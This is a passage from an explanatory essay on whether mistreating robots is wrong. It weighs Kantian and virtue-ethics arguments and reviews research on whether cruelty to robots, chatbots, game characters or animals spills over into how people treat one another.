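Kant's argument fits some of the evidence about robots well. Most adults in the experiments disapproved of abusing robots but denied that robots feel pain, and his argument allows for both views. It also helps explain why people talk about character mainly when a robot looks lifelike, since a lifelike robot is more likely to engage the feelings people need in dealing with one another.

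Some of Yang and colleagues' viewers gave reasons that closely resemble the causal reading, such as the warning that people who abuse robots may eventually mistreat animals or people. Fewer of the published answers sound like appeals to a duty to oneself. The clearest example is the remark that emulating a bully is disrespectful to one's own character.

Public condemnation fits the duty-to-oneself reading better than the causal reading, which is about regular mistreatment. Viewers condemned people after watching one short video, without knowing whether those people had ever mistreated a robot before or would ever hurt anyone. The claim that mistreatment reveals character explains this just as well. Many viewers seem to have been judging what sort of person would laugh while kicking a robot, much as Kant judged a man's heart by how he treated animals.

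Neither reading describes the people who apologised to hitchBOT or left Nao switched on because they did not want to act against its will. They spoke as if they owed something to the robot itself. Kant would say they had mistaken a duty regarding the robot for a duty to it.

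## Virtue ethics and what cruelty to a robot shows about a person

Kant's argument, even in the version about duties to oneself, works only if cruelty to robots changes the person who commits it. Virtue ethicists can condemn the cruelty even if it changes nobody. Their tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from people's character rather than from duties or results. A virtue is a settled good trait, such as kindness, and a vice is a settled bad one, such as cruelty. Virtue ethicists judge an act by asking what sort of person would do it, much as some viewers did in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*.

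### Vice without a victim

A character trait includes feelings and fantasies as well as actions. A kind person is happy to hear that someone else has been kind, and wants to help even when she can't. A man who spends his evenings happily imagining his neighbour in pain is cruel, even if the neighbour never finds out and comes to no harm.

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, applies virtue ethics to the treatment of robots. He thinks only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the pleasure is enough to make the act vicious. He deliberately avoids claiming that such cruelty leads to cruelty toward people, because researchers have argued for decades about whether violent media make people violent, and he expects an argument that depends on the answer to persuade only those who already agree.

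Besides the man who beats a doglike robot in a rage, Sparrow gives two examples:

- A man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects many people will find this racist and wrong.
- Your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this is wrong even if you never find out.

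He also considers whether the second act is wrong only because it would upset you. He replies that if nothing were wrong with it, it would be unclear why it should upset you so much.

These examples are persuasive, but the robots in them stand for particular people or groups, and the owner's contempt for those people explains most of what is wrong. By contrast, a man could enjoy beating a robot dog and still be devoted to his own dog, so the beating doesn't show contempt for dogs. If it shows a vice, the vice must be a more general pleasure in apparent suffering.

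One might also object that beating the black butler is only evidence of racism the man already had, so we should criticise his attitude, not the beating. Sparrow can reply that a vice consists partly of feelings and fantasies, so acting them out with pleasure is part of being cruel as well as a sign of it.

Even people who oppose protecting machines for their own sake use this kind of argument. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) rejects protections based on AI consciousness, but suggests that deliberately damaging humanlike objects may "reflect and reinforce" bad traits, which combines the revealing claim and the corrupting claim.

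### Why Sparrow gives no credit for kindness

If cruelty to a robot is real cruelty, kindness to a robot should presumably be real kindness. Sparrow denies this. He imagines an owner who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it gently, and he finds nothing in this to admire. His main argument for the asymmetry goes roughly as follows:

1. Kindness aims to benefit something that can be better or worse off.
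2. Every virtue requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good in life and how to achieve it. This includes knowing how the world works.
3. A person with practical wisdom knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness.
4. So treating a robot kindly is not an exercise of virtue.
5. Vice does not require practical wisdom, so a person can be cruel even if the cruelty is bound to fail.
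6. So people can show real vice towards robots but not real virtue.

Sparrow supports this by comparing attempts to harm with attempts to help. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when it is badly bungled, but we don't think that trying to help is nearly as good as helping. If an attempt to help is hopelessly inept, we may even doubt that the person cared much. He admits that this explains only why kindness to a robot deserves less praise than kindness to a dog, so he needs the argument from practical wisdom to explain why it deserves none.

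The comparison with murder is weaker than it looks, because a bungling murderer believes he might kill someone. A man who is certain that a robot feels nothing isn't trying to cause it pain, just as someone who shoots at a man-shaped target isn't attempting murder. To fault this man, Sparrow has to claim that pleasure in pretended cruelty is itself a vice. He accepts this, and says more generally that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. That is hard to accept, since many gentle people enjoy violent films.

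### Self-deception

Sparrow also thinks that whether a response to a robot shows kindness depends on what the person believes. Someone who winces when a man kicks a robot dog may do so out of concern for real dogs, which can be a sign of kindness. But Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones. People who seek out such experiences for the feelings they produce risk substituting a representation for the real thing. He thinks their response to a robot can't be virtuous if it seems delusional.

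He makes one exception, for a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real animal. That person may show real kindness to the robot, because the mistake doesn't reflect a lack of wisdom. But he leaves room for a stricter view, on which practical wisdom depends on the facts and not just on the information a person has.

Few of the people in the experiments were deluded in this way, and Kate Darling certainly wasn't when she comforted her Pleo. Sparrow would presumably say that stroking the toy was morally neutral, but that the distress that made her want to comfort it may have reflected well on her.

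### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. He grants that people may condemn vice more quickly than they praise virtue, but thinks this is a fault in people, who should praise kindness more, including kindness to robots.

He also argues that vice, like virtue, requires practical wisdom. To do wrong deliberately and repeatedly, a person must know something about the victim, how to harm it and why harming it is wrong. Someone who becomes cruel without realising it might not be vicious. So if a false belief prevents virtue, it should also prevent vice.

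Sparrow's critic is right that vice requires some knowledge, but Sparrow can accept that. A man who puts sugar in his rival's coffee, believing it is poison, knows what he wants to do and is wrong only about whether it will work. Sparrow only needs to show that this kind of mistake is no excuse, and it plainly isn't. But the criticism reveals a gap in Sparrow's account. A man who kicks a robot for pleasure and a woman who pats one may both know that it is a machine. Since she isn't deceived, Sparrow has to say that her kindness fails because nobody benefits from it.

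Coeckelbergh objects that counting kindness only when the recipient can benefit brings the robot's properties back into the argument. Virtue ethics seemed attractive because philosophers could judge the person without first deciding what a robot is. The objection is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that virtue ethics avoids that question entirely, but it is weaker against Sparrow, who openly assumes that robots feel nothing.

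Coeckelbergh asks how much a person can be deceived about a robot and still act virtuously toward it. A person may wrongly think that a remotely operated robot is intelligent, yet know that it is a machine. If one false belief ruled out virtue, hardly anyone could be kind to an animal, since most people have some false beliefs about animals. Sparrow needs to say which false beliefs rule it out. The obvious candidate is the belief that the recipient can benefit, because kindness depends on it.

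Coeckelbergh also compares robots with flight simulators. He argues that people might learn real kindness by practising on a robot, as pilots learn real skills in a simulator. This doesn't contradict Sparrow, who says he doesn't deny that someone could become kind this way. A child who practises on a robot dog may not yet have been kind to anyone, just as a pilot in a simulator hasn't flown anywhere.

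### Character as habit and practice

Both sides of this dispute treat character as something one person has. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing*, thinks this leaves out where character comes from. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, which people learn from each other. He also borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people absorb a social order as habits of feeling and moving, mostly without anyone intending it.

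On this account, a child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home, at school or at a football club, and may also kick animals and other children. When people at an electronics festival vandalised a sex robot called Samantha, the fault lay partly with them and partly with how men around them treat women. Coeckelbergh compares such behaviour to a dance with many choreographers. He still holds individuals responsible, but thinks they change more easily when the people around them change too. He also thinks they have to learn new ways of moving as well as new opinions.

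He says he is judging the present act in light of its history, not predicting how the person will treat people later. That keeps his argument separate from the corrupting claim, but it still relies on facts about the person's past. A stranger who sees one kick doesn't know whether it comes from years of bullying or is the person's first. The account fits Kai Cenat and his friends better, since they kicked their robot together for a large audience, probably in part to win other people's approval.

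### Robots as quasi-persons

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) use social recognition theory to explain why habits might form around robots but not around cars or toasters. In this theory, people's sense of who they are depends on how others acknowledge them. A social robot seems to recognise its user, and the user responds to it as a sort of person. Cappuccio and colleagues call the robot a "pseudo-person" because it understands nothing and only the human recognises the other.

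Most social robots obey their owners and never object or judge them. Owners therefore experience being a master without the wisdom or accountability that people usually expect from someone in authority. Cappuccio and colleagues worry that owners will come to enjoy this power and feel entitled to it, and in the worst case will mistreat living beings.

They consider the objection that anyone with a little practical wisdom can tell a robot from a person. They reply that habits form largely without reflection, so knowing that a robot isn't a person doesn't prevent them from forming. They also think practical wisdom includes well-trained feelings, not only correct beliefs. So they disagree with Sparrow about kindness and think people can develop virtues as well as vices in their relationships with robots.

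They then describe a paradox, which they call "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing". Companies encourage customers to respond to a social robot as if it were someone, but also to own it, order it about and throw it away. Cappuccio and colleagues compare this to slavery. They even suspect that robot servants could corrupt an owner more than human slaves would, because a human slave might at least make the master feel questioned. (They mean the effect on the owner, not the wrong done to the slave, which has no counterpart in a robot that feels nothing.)

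The researchers find neither obvious solution to the paradox satisfactory, and they leave it unsolved. If engineers make robots less lifelike, the robots will be worse companions for children and patients. If owners learn to care more about their robots, they may become too attached to use them or let them go, and the robots will still be property.

Most of this restates the corrupting claim in more detail, and they admit that there is little evidence on how the corruption would develop. One of their examples also counts against the claim. They imagine a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots or kick new prototypes as they walk, and who gets used to seeing robots as mere machines. They don't blame him, because he never had a social relationship with the robots. But if he can learn to see a lifelike robot as a machine, perhaps an owner can too. And if suppressing one's feelings for robots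 damages empathy, as they warn elsewhere, this worker should be especially at risk.

### The first test of the asymmetry

Sparrow reported that audiences at his talks seemed to share his intuition, but he had no formal evidence. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, as the first experiment on the question. They prepared 40 very short stories and used pilot ratings to sort them into ten levels, from least to most morally permissible behaviour. Each level had one story for each of four classical virtues: prudence, justice, courage and temperance.

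In the worst justice story, a man rapes a humanoid robot while it cries. In the next worst, a woman trips a cleaning robot and laughs. In one of the best, a woman shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet. In the best courage story, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

The researchers randomly assigned 146 American adults to one level each, about 15 per level. Participants rated the person in each of the four stories on 24 statements about virtue, from 1 to 10. They then answered three questions about how permissible the behaviour was, how right it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved.

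Wang and colleagues plotted the virtue ratings against the permissibility ratings and compared how well several types of curve fitted. They reasoned that if Sparrow is right, the curve should be steep for cruel behaviour and flatter for kind behaviour. A cubic curve fitted best and explained about half of the variation. They classed it as symmetrical and concluded that people praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

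This comparison hardly tests the asymmetry. A cubic curve, *y* = *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d*, is symmetrical only in that it looks the same after half a turn around one point, which can be anywhere. If that point lies at the kind end of the scale, the curve can be steep for cruelty and flat for kindness, as Sparrow would predict. The researchers also classed a quadratic curve as symmetrical, although part of a parabola looks like the bent line they drew for Sparrow's hypothesis.

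In a more useful test, a line with a simple bend fit the ratings barely better than a straight one. For courage, the bend raised the variation explained from 48.9% to 49.2%, and the gains for the other virtues were about as small. This is some evidence against Sparrow's prediction, but both axes measure approval, and one includes a question about blame and praise. If people condemn more strongly than they praise, both ratings would shift together and the line could stay straight.

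The published averages allow a more direct check. The table shows how far the virtue ratings at each level were from the scale's midpoint of 5.5, averaged over all four stories and four virtues.

| Levels compared | Worse behaviour: points below midpoint | Better behaviour: points above midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 and 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 and 8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 and 7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
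| 5 and 6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

At the extremes, condemnation and praise were equally strong. Elsewhere people praised more than they condemned, the opposite of what Sparrow would expect. But the midpoint of the scale may not be what people regard as neutral, and nobody knows whether rape and the rescue of a robot arm are equally far from neutral.

The statements probably also raised bad people's scores. The researchers adapted them from a questionnaire about personal competence, and the temperance statements include ones about setting challenging goals and pursuing them steadily. One story is about Dr Grace, who transfers patients' consciousness into robot bodies and treats humans and robots as disposable. She averaged 5.23 for temperance, close to the midpoint, presumably because she has challenging goals.

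The permissibility ratings also had low measured reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.288. Alpha measures how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The questions were about how "permissible/impermissible" or "right/wrong" the behaviour was, but the answers ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so people may not have known which end meant what. The true reliability may be higher than 0.288, because a scale that unreliable should not correlate above about 0.54 (the square root of 0.288) with anything, but these ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.70 with the virtue ratings. Even so, the shape of the curve depends on where these ratings place each story.

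Participants didn't distinguish between the four virtues either. Their ratings of the four correlated above 0.9, and a factor analysis, which looks for the traits behind a set of answers, found only one. Wang and colleagues think participants were just rating behaviour from good to bad. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants saw the rescuer as kind or the rapist as cruel, which is what Sparrow's argument is about.

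Many of the stories also aren't really about kindness or cruelty to robots. In some of the bad ones, a worker gets injured or a man leaves a baby behind at a lift, and in one of the best, a man pays for his shopping after a robot cashier malfunctions. In other stories the robot cries or expresses gratitude, so readers may have imagined a machine that can feel. Sparrow would agree that kindness to such a machine is real kindness. A fairer test would be to tell every reader that the robot feels nothing and vary only how someone treats it.

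No experiment could refute Sparrow, because he also makes a claim about how people ought to judge, defending his intuition as "how things should be". However, he addresses his argument mainly to people who share the intuition, so the argument would matter less if few people did. A symmetrical result wouldn't prove Coeckelbergh right either, though it would suggest that people already praise kindness to robots more than he fears.

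### Research, play and enjoyment

An obvious objection is that people kick robots for many reasons, most of which show no vice. Sparrow largely agrees. In Monash Lens he discusses a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a doglike robot in the head. He calls her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggests that people may have good reason to kick military and police robots in public streets. Kicking a robot to protest surveillance is no more cruel than kicking one to test its balance.

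Intention therefore matters, but it doesn't settle every case. An engineer with a good reason to kick a robot may also enjoy kicking it, and then it matters why. He may enjoy the good engineering that lets the robot recover, or he may enjoy its apparent pain. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether he would enjoy it just as much if the robot didn't stagger or whimper. Someone who would enjoy smashing a printer just as much probably likes the destruction rather than the apparent suffering.

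Someone who plays a villain, on stage or in a game with a robot, may enjoy the story or the skill without enjoying the thought of pain, so Sparrow's claim about enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is too broad. He could make his argument about robots with only the narrower claim that it is vicious to enjoy apparent suffering because it looks like suffering.

Mistreating a robot can also show vices other than cruelty. The man who beats his robot dog in a rage may get no pleasure from it, and he mainly shows a violent temper. The owner of the two butlers shows racism whether or not he enjoys the beatings.

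A person's purpose can change how we should judge even extreme behaviour toward robots. Cappuccio and colleagues compare a man who obsessively collects sex robots to rape and torture them with one who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They think the first man is almost certainly vicious, but that we should judge the second differently because he is trying to become less violent.

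Observers can't see any of this directly, and they may misread what they do see. Anyone watching a short video of Bartneck's participants giggling as they hammered a robot might have taken them for sadists, though they may just have been tense.

A single act may also reveal more about the situation than about the person. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from psychological experiments that situations shape behaviour so strongly that character traits may not exist. The robot experiments fit his argument, since nearly everyone agreed to hit Pepper when a scientist handed them a mallet. Cappuccio and colleagues reply that such experiments record only outward behaviour and so miss inner struggles. Aristotle distinguished a person who does wrong happily from one who gives in against their better judgement, and either might hit the robot.

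This reply preserves the idea of character but makes character harder to judge from a video. If a man laughs while kicking a robot, viewers can reasonably suspect that he enjoyed something cruel at that moment. To conclude that he is a cruel person, they would need to see a pattern, such as how the owner of the two butlers always treats the black one.

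## Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people and animals

Unlike Sparrow's argument, the causal reading of Kant's argument depends on the prediction that people who mistreat robots will go on to treat others worse. Some of the viewers who condemned robot abuse made the same prediction. Few researchers have tried to test it, and so far no study seems to have shown that mistreating robots makes people crueller.

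### Four possible relations

Suppose a survey found that people who hurt robots also hurt people and animals more often than others do. Hurting robots may have made them crueller, as the corrupting claim holds, or a bad temper or lack of sympathy may lead them to do both. In the second case, taking away their robots would not protect people or animals.

It is also possible that hurting a robot relieves aggression, so that a man who kicks his robot is gentler with his children that evening. Or there may be no relation between how someone treats robots and how they treat people and animals.

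The survey couldn't separate corruption from a shared trait, because both predict the same correlation. Researchers would have to make some people hurt robots and see what changed:

| Relation | Do people who hurt robots hurt others more? | Effect of making people hurt robots |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Yes | They treat others worse |
| Shared trait | Yes | None |
| Relief | Unclear, since angry people may do both | They treat others better |
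| No relation | No | None |

More than one of these explanations may be true, for example if hurting robots makes only violent people worse. When researchers can't run an experiment, the order of events gives some evidence. If hurting robots makes people crueler to humans and animals, the cruelty to robots should come first.

### Experiments with chatbots

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to mistreat a physical robot and then measured how they treated other people or animals. The closest experiment used a chatbot.

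For *How Human Is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges recruited 200 Americans who supervise other employees. They worked with ChatGPT on a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, and then on an ethical dilemma about the same company. The researchers randomly assigned each person to respond to ChatGPT's answers with praise, blame, anger or a neutral tone. The blame group told ChatGPT it should feel ashamed.

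Everyone then wrote an email to an imagined subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting an important test on a new product. Two raters who didn't know which group each writer belonged to scored the emails for hostility and disappointment from 1 to 5. In the 151 emails that remained in the analysis, hostility averaged 2.08 after blame and 1.21 after praise, and disappointment averaged 2.78 after blame and 1.61 after praise.

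These differences are fairly large, but Bernays and colleagues report no difference between the blame group and the neutral group, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher or praising it may have made them gentler. Only the first would support the claim that mistreating machines corrupts people. They also don't report that people who had expressed anger at ChatGPT wrote harsher emails than others.

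Writing the email also closely resembled what the participants had just been doing. After several rounds of telling ChatGPT that its work was shameful, they had to respond to another piece of poor work. They may have reused the same tone without becoming crueller, and the effect may have worn off within the hour.

Other experiments test whether dealing with an AI system, without being told to mistreat it, changes how people treat each other. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), 1,261 people took part in two studies. According to *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they all worked with the same language model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding, and they later judged another person's work more harshly. The difference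 was 0.24 standard deviations. As in the email experiment, though, the comparison group may have caused the difference, since working with a pleasant "Alex" could have made people more generous.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. In two experiments, 4,171 people played ten rounds with a partner they believed was either a bot or a human. These partners were all simple programs following the same strategies. Participants then played with a real person.

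People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with a new person afterward, with odds of cooperating 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. In the first, they tended to suspect that the new partner wasn't real, which could explain some of the drop, but the second experiment largely removed this problem. Lower empathy for the bot partly accounted for the effect.

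This is good evidence that some kind of spillover from machines to people occurs. It doesn't directly support the corrupting claim, which is about how people treat the machine, because Harrell and Traeger controlled for how cooperatively each person had treated the first partner. They also found that a selfish first partner made people less cooperative later, equally so for bots and supposed humans, but with the selfish bots, the machine was mistreating the person.

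Some research suggests that seeing robots as too human may lead people to treat each other worse. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes a study in which people who saw robots behave emotionally, for instance by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane practices such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. The proposed explanation is that people began to see robots and humans as more alike, which made the humans seem less human. If so, encouraging people to treat robots as fellow beings might not make them kinder to each other.

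Gu and colleagues use the term "norm leakage" for when habits people form with AI carry over to how they treat other people, but say nobody yet knows how long this lasts or how much it matters outside the laboratory. There is even less evidence about abuse. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, note that companies don't publish people's conversations with their voice assistants, so outsiders can't tell how often users insult them. Some of those insults may be jokes or a way of releasing tension. Lima and Morisseau see little evidence that people who abuse assistants go on to treat people the same way.

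### Whether the same people abuse robots and others

Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, looked on Twitter for a trait that might underlie abuse of both robots and people. They chose 40 people who had tweeted at one of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. Half had written something abusive, ranging from threats and sexual or racist remarks to calling the robot stupid. The researchers then read 50 other tweets by each person, 25 from before the tweet to the robot and 25 from after.

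About 15% of the other tweets by people who had abused a robot were abusive, compared with 3% of tweets by people who had not. This fits well with the idea that the same personality trait leads to both kinds of abuse. Strait and colleagues recognise that a bad mood could also explain the difference, because they collected the tweets posted closest in time to the one aimed at the robot.

It also fits the corruption explanation, since abusing robots could have made these people ruder to everyone. The researchers could have checked whether the abuse increased after the tweet to the robot, but they report only one figure covering the time before and after it. The comparison would still have been weak, because each group had 20 people and there was only one known insult per person.

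The best-known attacks on a robot by members of the public took place in a Japanese shopping mall, where researchers had a humanoid robot move around the corridors. Children blocked its way, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine, and published the results in 2016. Most of the children said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed abusing it. Most also thought it was more like a human than a machine, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

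Enjoying the abuse of a robot that seems human and aware is more worrying than shoving it out of curiosity, which is fairly innocent because children often test how things react. Such enjoyment also conflicts with the idea that seeing a robot as humanlike always protects it. Nobody tracked how these children treated classmates or pets, so the interviews can't show whether the attacks changed them or whether they were already rough with others.

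### A fictional character or something more

With so little direct evidence, the debate relies on comparisons. Sweeney (2022) argues in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* that people respond to a social robot much as they do to a fictional character. Someone can leave a cinema in tears and be laughing about it minutes later because they know nobody was hurt. She expects distress about a damaged robot to fade in the same way, and sees little reason to think damaging one will change how a person treats living things.

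Sweeney also considers whether people could learn violence by practising on robots. She accepts that kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person, but argues that it feels different because a student who learns to fight by training on a robot never feels sweat, warmth or blood, and never has to overcome the emotional barrier to hurting someone. She thinks we have more reason to fear a person who thoughtlessly kills an insect than one who needlessly damages a robot.

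The philosopher Simon Coghlan thinks some robots might prompt pity or cruelty in a way that characters in films do not. In The Conversation's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, he imagines one that cannot talk but struggles when someone attacks it, staggers, tries to flee and turns to other people for help. He concludes only that cruelty to such a robot could encourage cruelty to sentient beings, even in people who know that the robot feels nothing. He is particularly concerned about animals, because the law does little to protect them, and about young children, because their characters are still forming.

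Sweeney's argument is stronger for adults than for children, because it depends on people knowing that the robot feels nothing. She says she would reconsider if people came to believe otherwise. Most adults seem to know that robots feel nothing, but the children in Reinecke and colleagues' experiments thought a robot was hurt nearly as much as a boy. A five-year-old who kicks a robot may therefore be practising what he believes is real cruelty. Guingrich and Graziano similarly argue in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that whether AI is conscious matters less here than the fact that people can consider it conscious.

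Sweeney cites one 2021 study in which ways of talking that children had practised with an artificial agent didn't appear to carry over to their general conversations with people. She suggests that children may keep the two apart. This is mildly reassuring, but a loss of sympathy would be harder to confine to robots than a way of talking.

### Violent video games

Players of violent games, like people who abuse robots, cause apparent suffering while knowing that nobody is hurt. Researchers disagree mostly about whether these games have a tiny effect on players or none.

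In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played more violent games became slightly more physically aggressive than their earlier behaviour predicted, with a standardised effect of about 0.08 after controlling for other differences. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, and reported a correlation of 0.059, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in aggression. In the studies that used the best methods, the correlation was 0.012, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

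Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published their analysis plan before studying about 1,000 British teenagers, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. They found no link between playing violent games and the aggressive behaviour that the teenagers' carers reported.

The study most relevant to the claim that cruelty to robots corrupts people is a 2019 experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues. They assigned adults to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful game *The Sims 3* daily for two months, or to play no game. Playing the violent game did not make people measurably more aggressive, either at the end of the two months or two months later.

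Sweeney also relies on games, but part of her argument is weak. She rightly says that it proves little if school shooters have played violent games, because correlation isn't causation. Yet she then uses another correlation, that teenagers who play games have better mental health and are closer to their families, to suggest that games are good for them.

The evidence on video games is the best reason to doubt that hurting an unfeeling robot makes adults much crueller. It doesn't settle the question, because a player presses buttons, usually has a goal set by the game, and often faces enemies who shoot back. Someone who kicks a robot makes the same movement as someone who kicks a dog, and the robot may plead or try to get away. Cushman's volunteers found even pretend attacks stressful to perform. Repeated kicking might weaken that aversion in a way that pressing buttons can't, but nobody seems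 to have tested this.

### Cruelty to animals

Sweeney notes that Darling supports her argument by citing laws in many American states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. The two kinds of abuse are linked, but it is much less clear that one causes the other.

In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for abusing animals in Massachusetts with those of 153 neighbours of the same sex and a similar age. The abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violence and about four times as likely to have a record of property crime. The animal abuse was no more likely to come before their other offences than after them. In 2013 Glenn Walters combined the research on animal cruelty and crime and found that cruelty was linked about as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime.

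A shared trait explains this pattern better than hardening does. Being impulsive and indifferent to others could lead someone both to kick a dog and to steal cars. Kicking a dog might dull their sympathy for people in pain, but it wouldn't obviously lead them to steal cars. Criminal records miss most childhood cruelty, though, so some of the abusers may have started with animals long before anyone caught them, and the experiment that would settle the question would be unethical.

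Animals are in some ways a closer comparison to robots than video games are, since both a dog and a lifelike robot respond to a kick by staggering or crying out. But hurting dogs may harden people only because they know the pain is real, so the research on animals offers little support for the corrupting claim about robots. If anything, it suggests that robot abuse could be a warning sign, which is closer to the revealing claim. Strait and colleagues' results also suggest this.

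### Letting off steam

Sweeney suggests that damaging robots might be a safe way to release aggression, but research on venting casts doubt on this. In an experiment published in 2002, Brad Bushman made 600 students angry and had some of them hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had angered them. Those students ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly.

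In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman combined the results of 154 studies, which had more than 10,000 participants in total. Calming activities such as meditation reduced anger, while activities that raise arousal, such as jogging, had almost no effect on it overall.

Relief is therefore the least likely of the four relations, at least for angry people. Hitting a robot that cries is similar to hitting a punching bag, and nothing in this research suggests that the crying would help relieve anger. But the research offers little evidence about people who abuse robots out of boredom or for laughs, as Kai Cenat and his friends apparently did, because they may have had no anger to release.

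### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning adults to three groups for two months. Several times a week, one group would shake and hit a lifelike robot that cries and tries to get away. Another would do the same to an ordinary object of similar size and value, such as a printer. The third would use the robot normally.

The printer group matters most, because hitting anything for two months or following strange orders might make people more irritable. If the people who hit the robot later treated others worse than the people who hit the printer did, the robot's apparent suffering would be the likely cause.

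The researchers would also need to measure how people behave, since people who have spent weeks hitting a crying robot may guess the purpose of a questionnaire about kindness and adjust their answers. They could have each participant deal with a slow and annoying stranger, or handle a nervous dog under supervision, and ask observers who don't know which group the participant was in to rate the participant's behavior. They should do this before the two-month period, just after it and again several months later.

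If people treated others worse after hitting the robot, that would support the idea that cruelty to robots makes people crueler, while better treatment would support the idea that it relieves aggression. If their treatment of others didn't change, the researchers could check whether the people who hit the robot most eagerly were already the harshest toward others at the start. That would suggest that the same trait underlies both behaviors. Otherwise, the two may be unrelated.

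The experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Tey and colleagues' studies. It would need about 1,100 per group if the effect is as small as the one Drummond and colleagues found for video games. Most experiments on robot mistreatment have been far smaller, so even if one of them had looked for spillover and found none, that would have been weak evidence that spillover doesn't happen.

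Another problem is that someone who is only following instructions may not form a habit, and most of the people who agreed to hit Pepper did so because a scientist had asked them to. Wieringa's method would help, because her participants had their own reason to shake the robot: it shortened a boring task. But the researchers would then have to make sure that every group shook the robot the same amount.

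Researchers couldn't ethically have young children mistreat robots, because doing so might make the children crueller. They could instead test whether discouraging rough treatment of a robot makes children gentler, by giving some families a robot that objects when a child handles it roughly and others one that doesn't, and then observing how the children treat their pets and siblings.

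## What each explanation implies for law and robot design

Lawmakers and engineers can't wait for that experiment, because companies already sell lifelike robots. Their decisions should depend on why mistreating a robot is bad, if it is bad at all. Two people might both object when a man kicks Spot, but they should want different laws if one thinks robots suffer and the other thinks mistreating robots makes people crueller.

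If robots can suffer, lawmakers should protect every robot that can, whatever it looks like. They should protect it from its owner at home as well as from strangers in the street, as they do with dogs. A robot that whimpers but feels nothing would need no protection.

If the danger is that mistreating robots makes people crueller, the law has reason to protect a robot that whimpers but not a filing cabinet. A ban on mistreating such robots would have to cover private homes, since people can form habits there too. Engineers could remove the danger without a ban by building robots that don't whimper.

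The claim that abuse reveals character gives weaker support to both measures. A man who enjoys a robot's apparent pain does not become kinder when someone takes the robot away or replaces it with a plain box. But the claim might justify treating the abuse as a warning sign. According to Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), Darling has asked whether mistreating a social robot could be an early sign of an abusive personality.

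Other people may mainly want to spare onlookers distress, or to protect owners:

| Reason for protecting robots | Robots to protect | From their owners, in private? | Alternative to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| They may suffer | Any that may be sentient | Yes | Build robots that can't suffer |
| Mistreating them makes people crueller | Lifelike ones | Yes | Make robots less lifelike |
| Mistreating them reveals cruelty | Lifelike ones, if any | Only as a warning sign | Look into how the person treats others |
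| Seeing the abuse upsets people | Lifelike ones | No | Make robots less lifelike |
| Owners lose something | Any that someone owns | No | Make the culprit pay |

Kamil Mamak, a legal scholar whom Flattery cites, is concerned about onlookers. He would not ban private violence against robots.

### Darling's proposal

In the best-known proposal for a law, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) considered giving robotic companions limited protection modelled on laws against animal abuse. One of her reasons was Kant's argument. She suggested that protecting robots may encourage adults and children to behave "in a way that we generally regard as morally correct" (quoted in Slashdot, *Social Robots May Gain Legal Rights, Says MIT Researcher*).

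Her other reason was attachment. If people protect animals because they are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities, they may want to protect social robots "regardless of their capacities" too. This argument doesn't depend on evidence that cruelty spreads. But it is mostly a prediction about what people will want, and people's attachments are a poor guide to what deserves protection, since many people who love dogs eat pigs.

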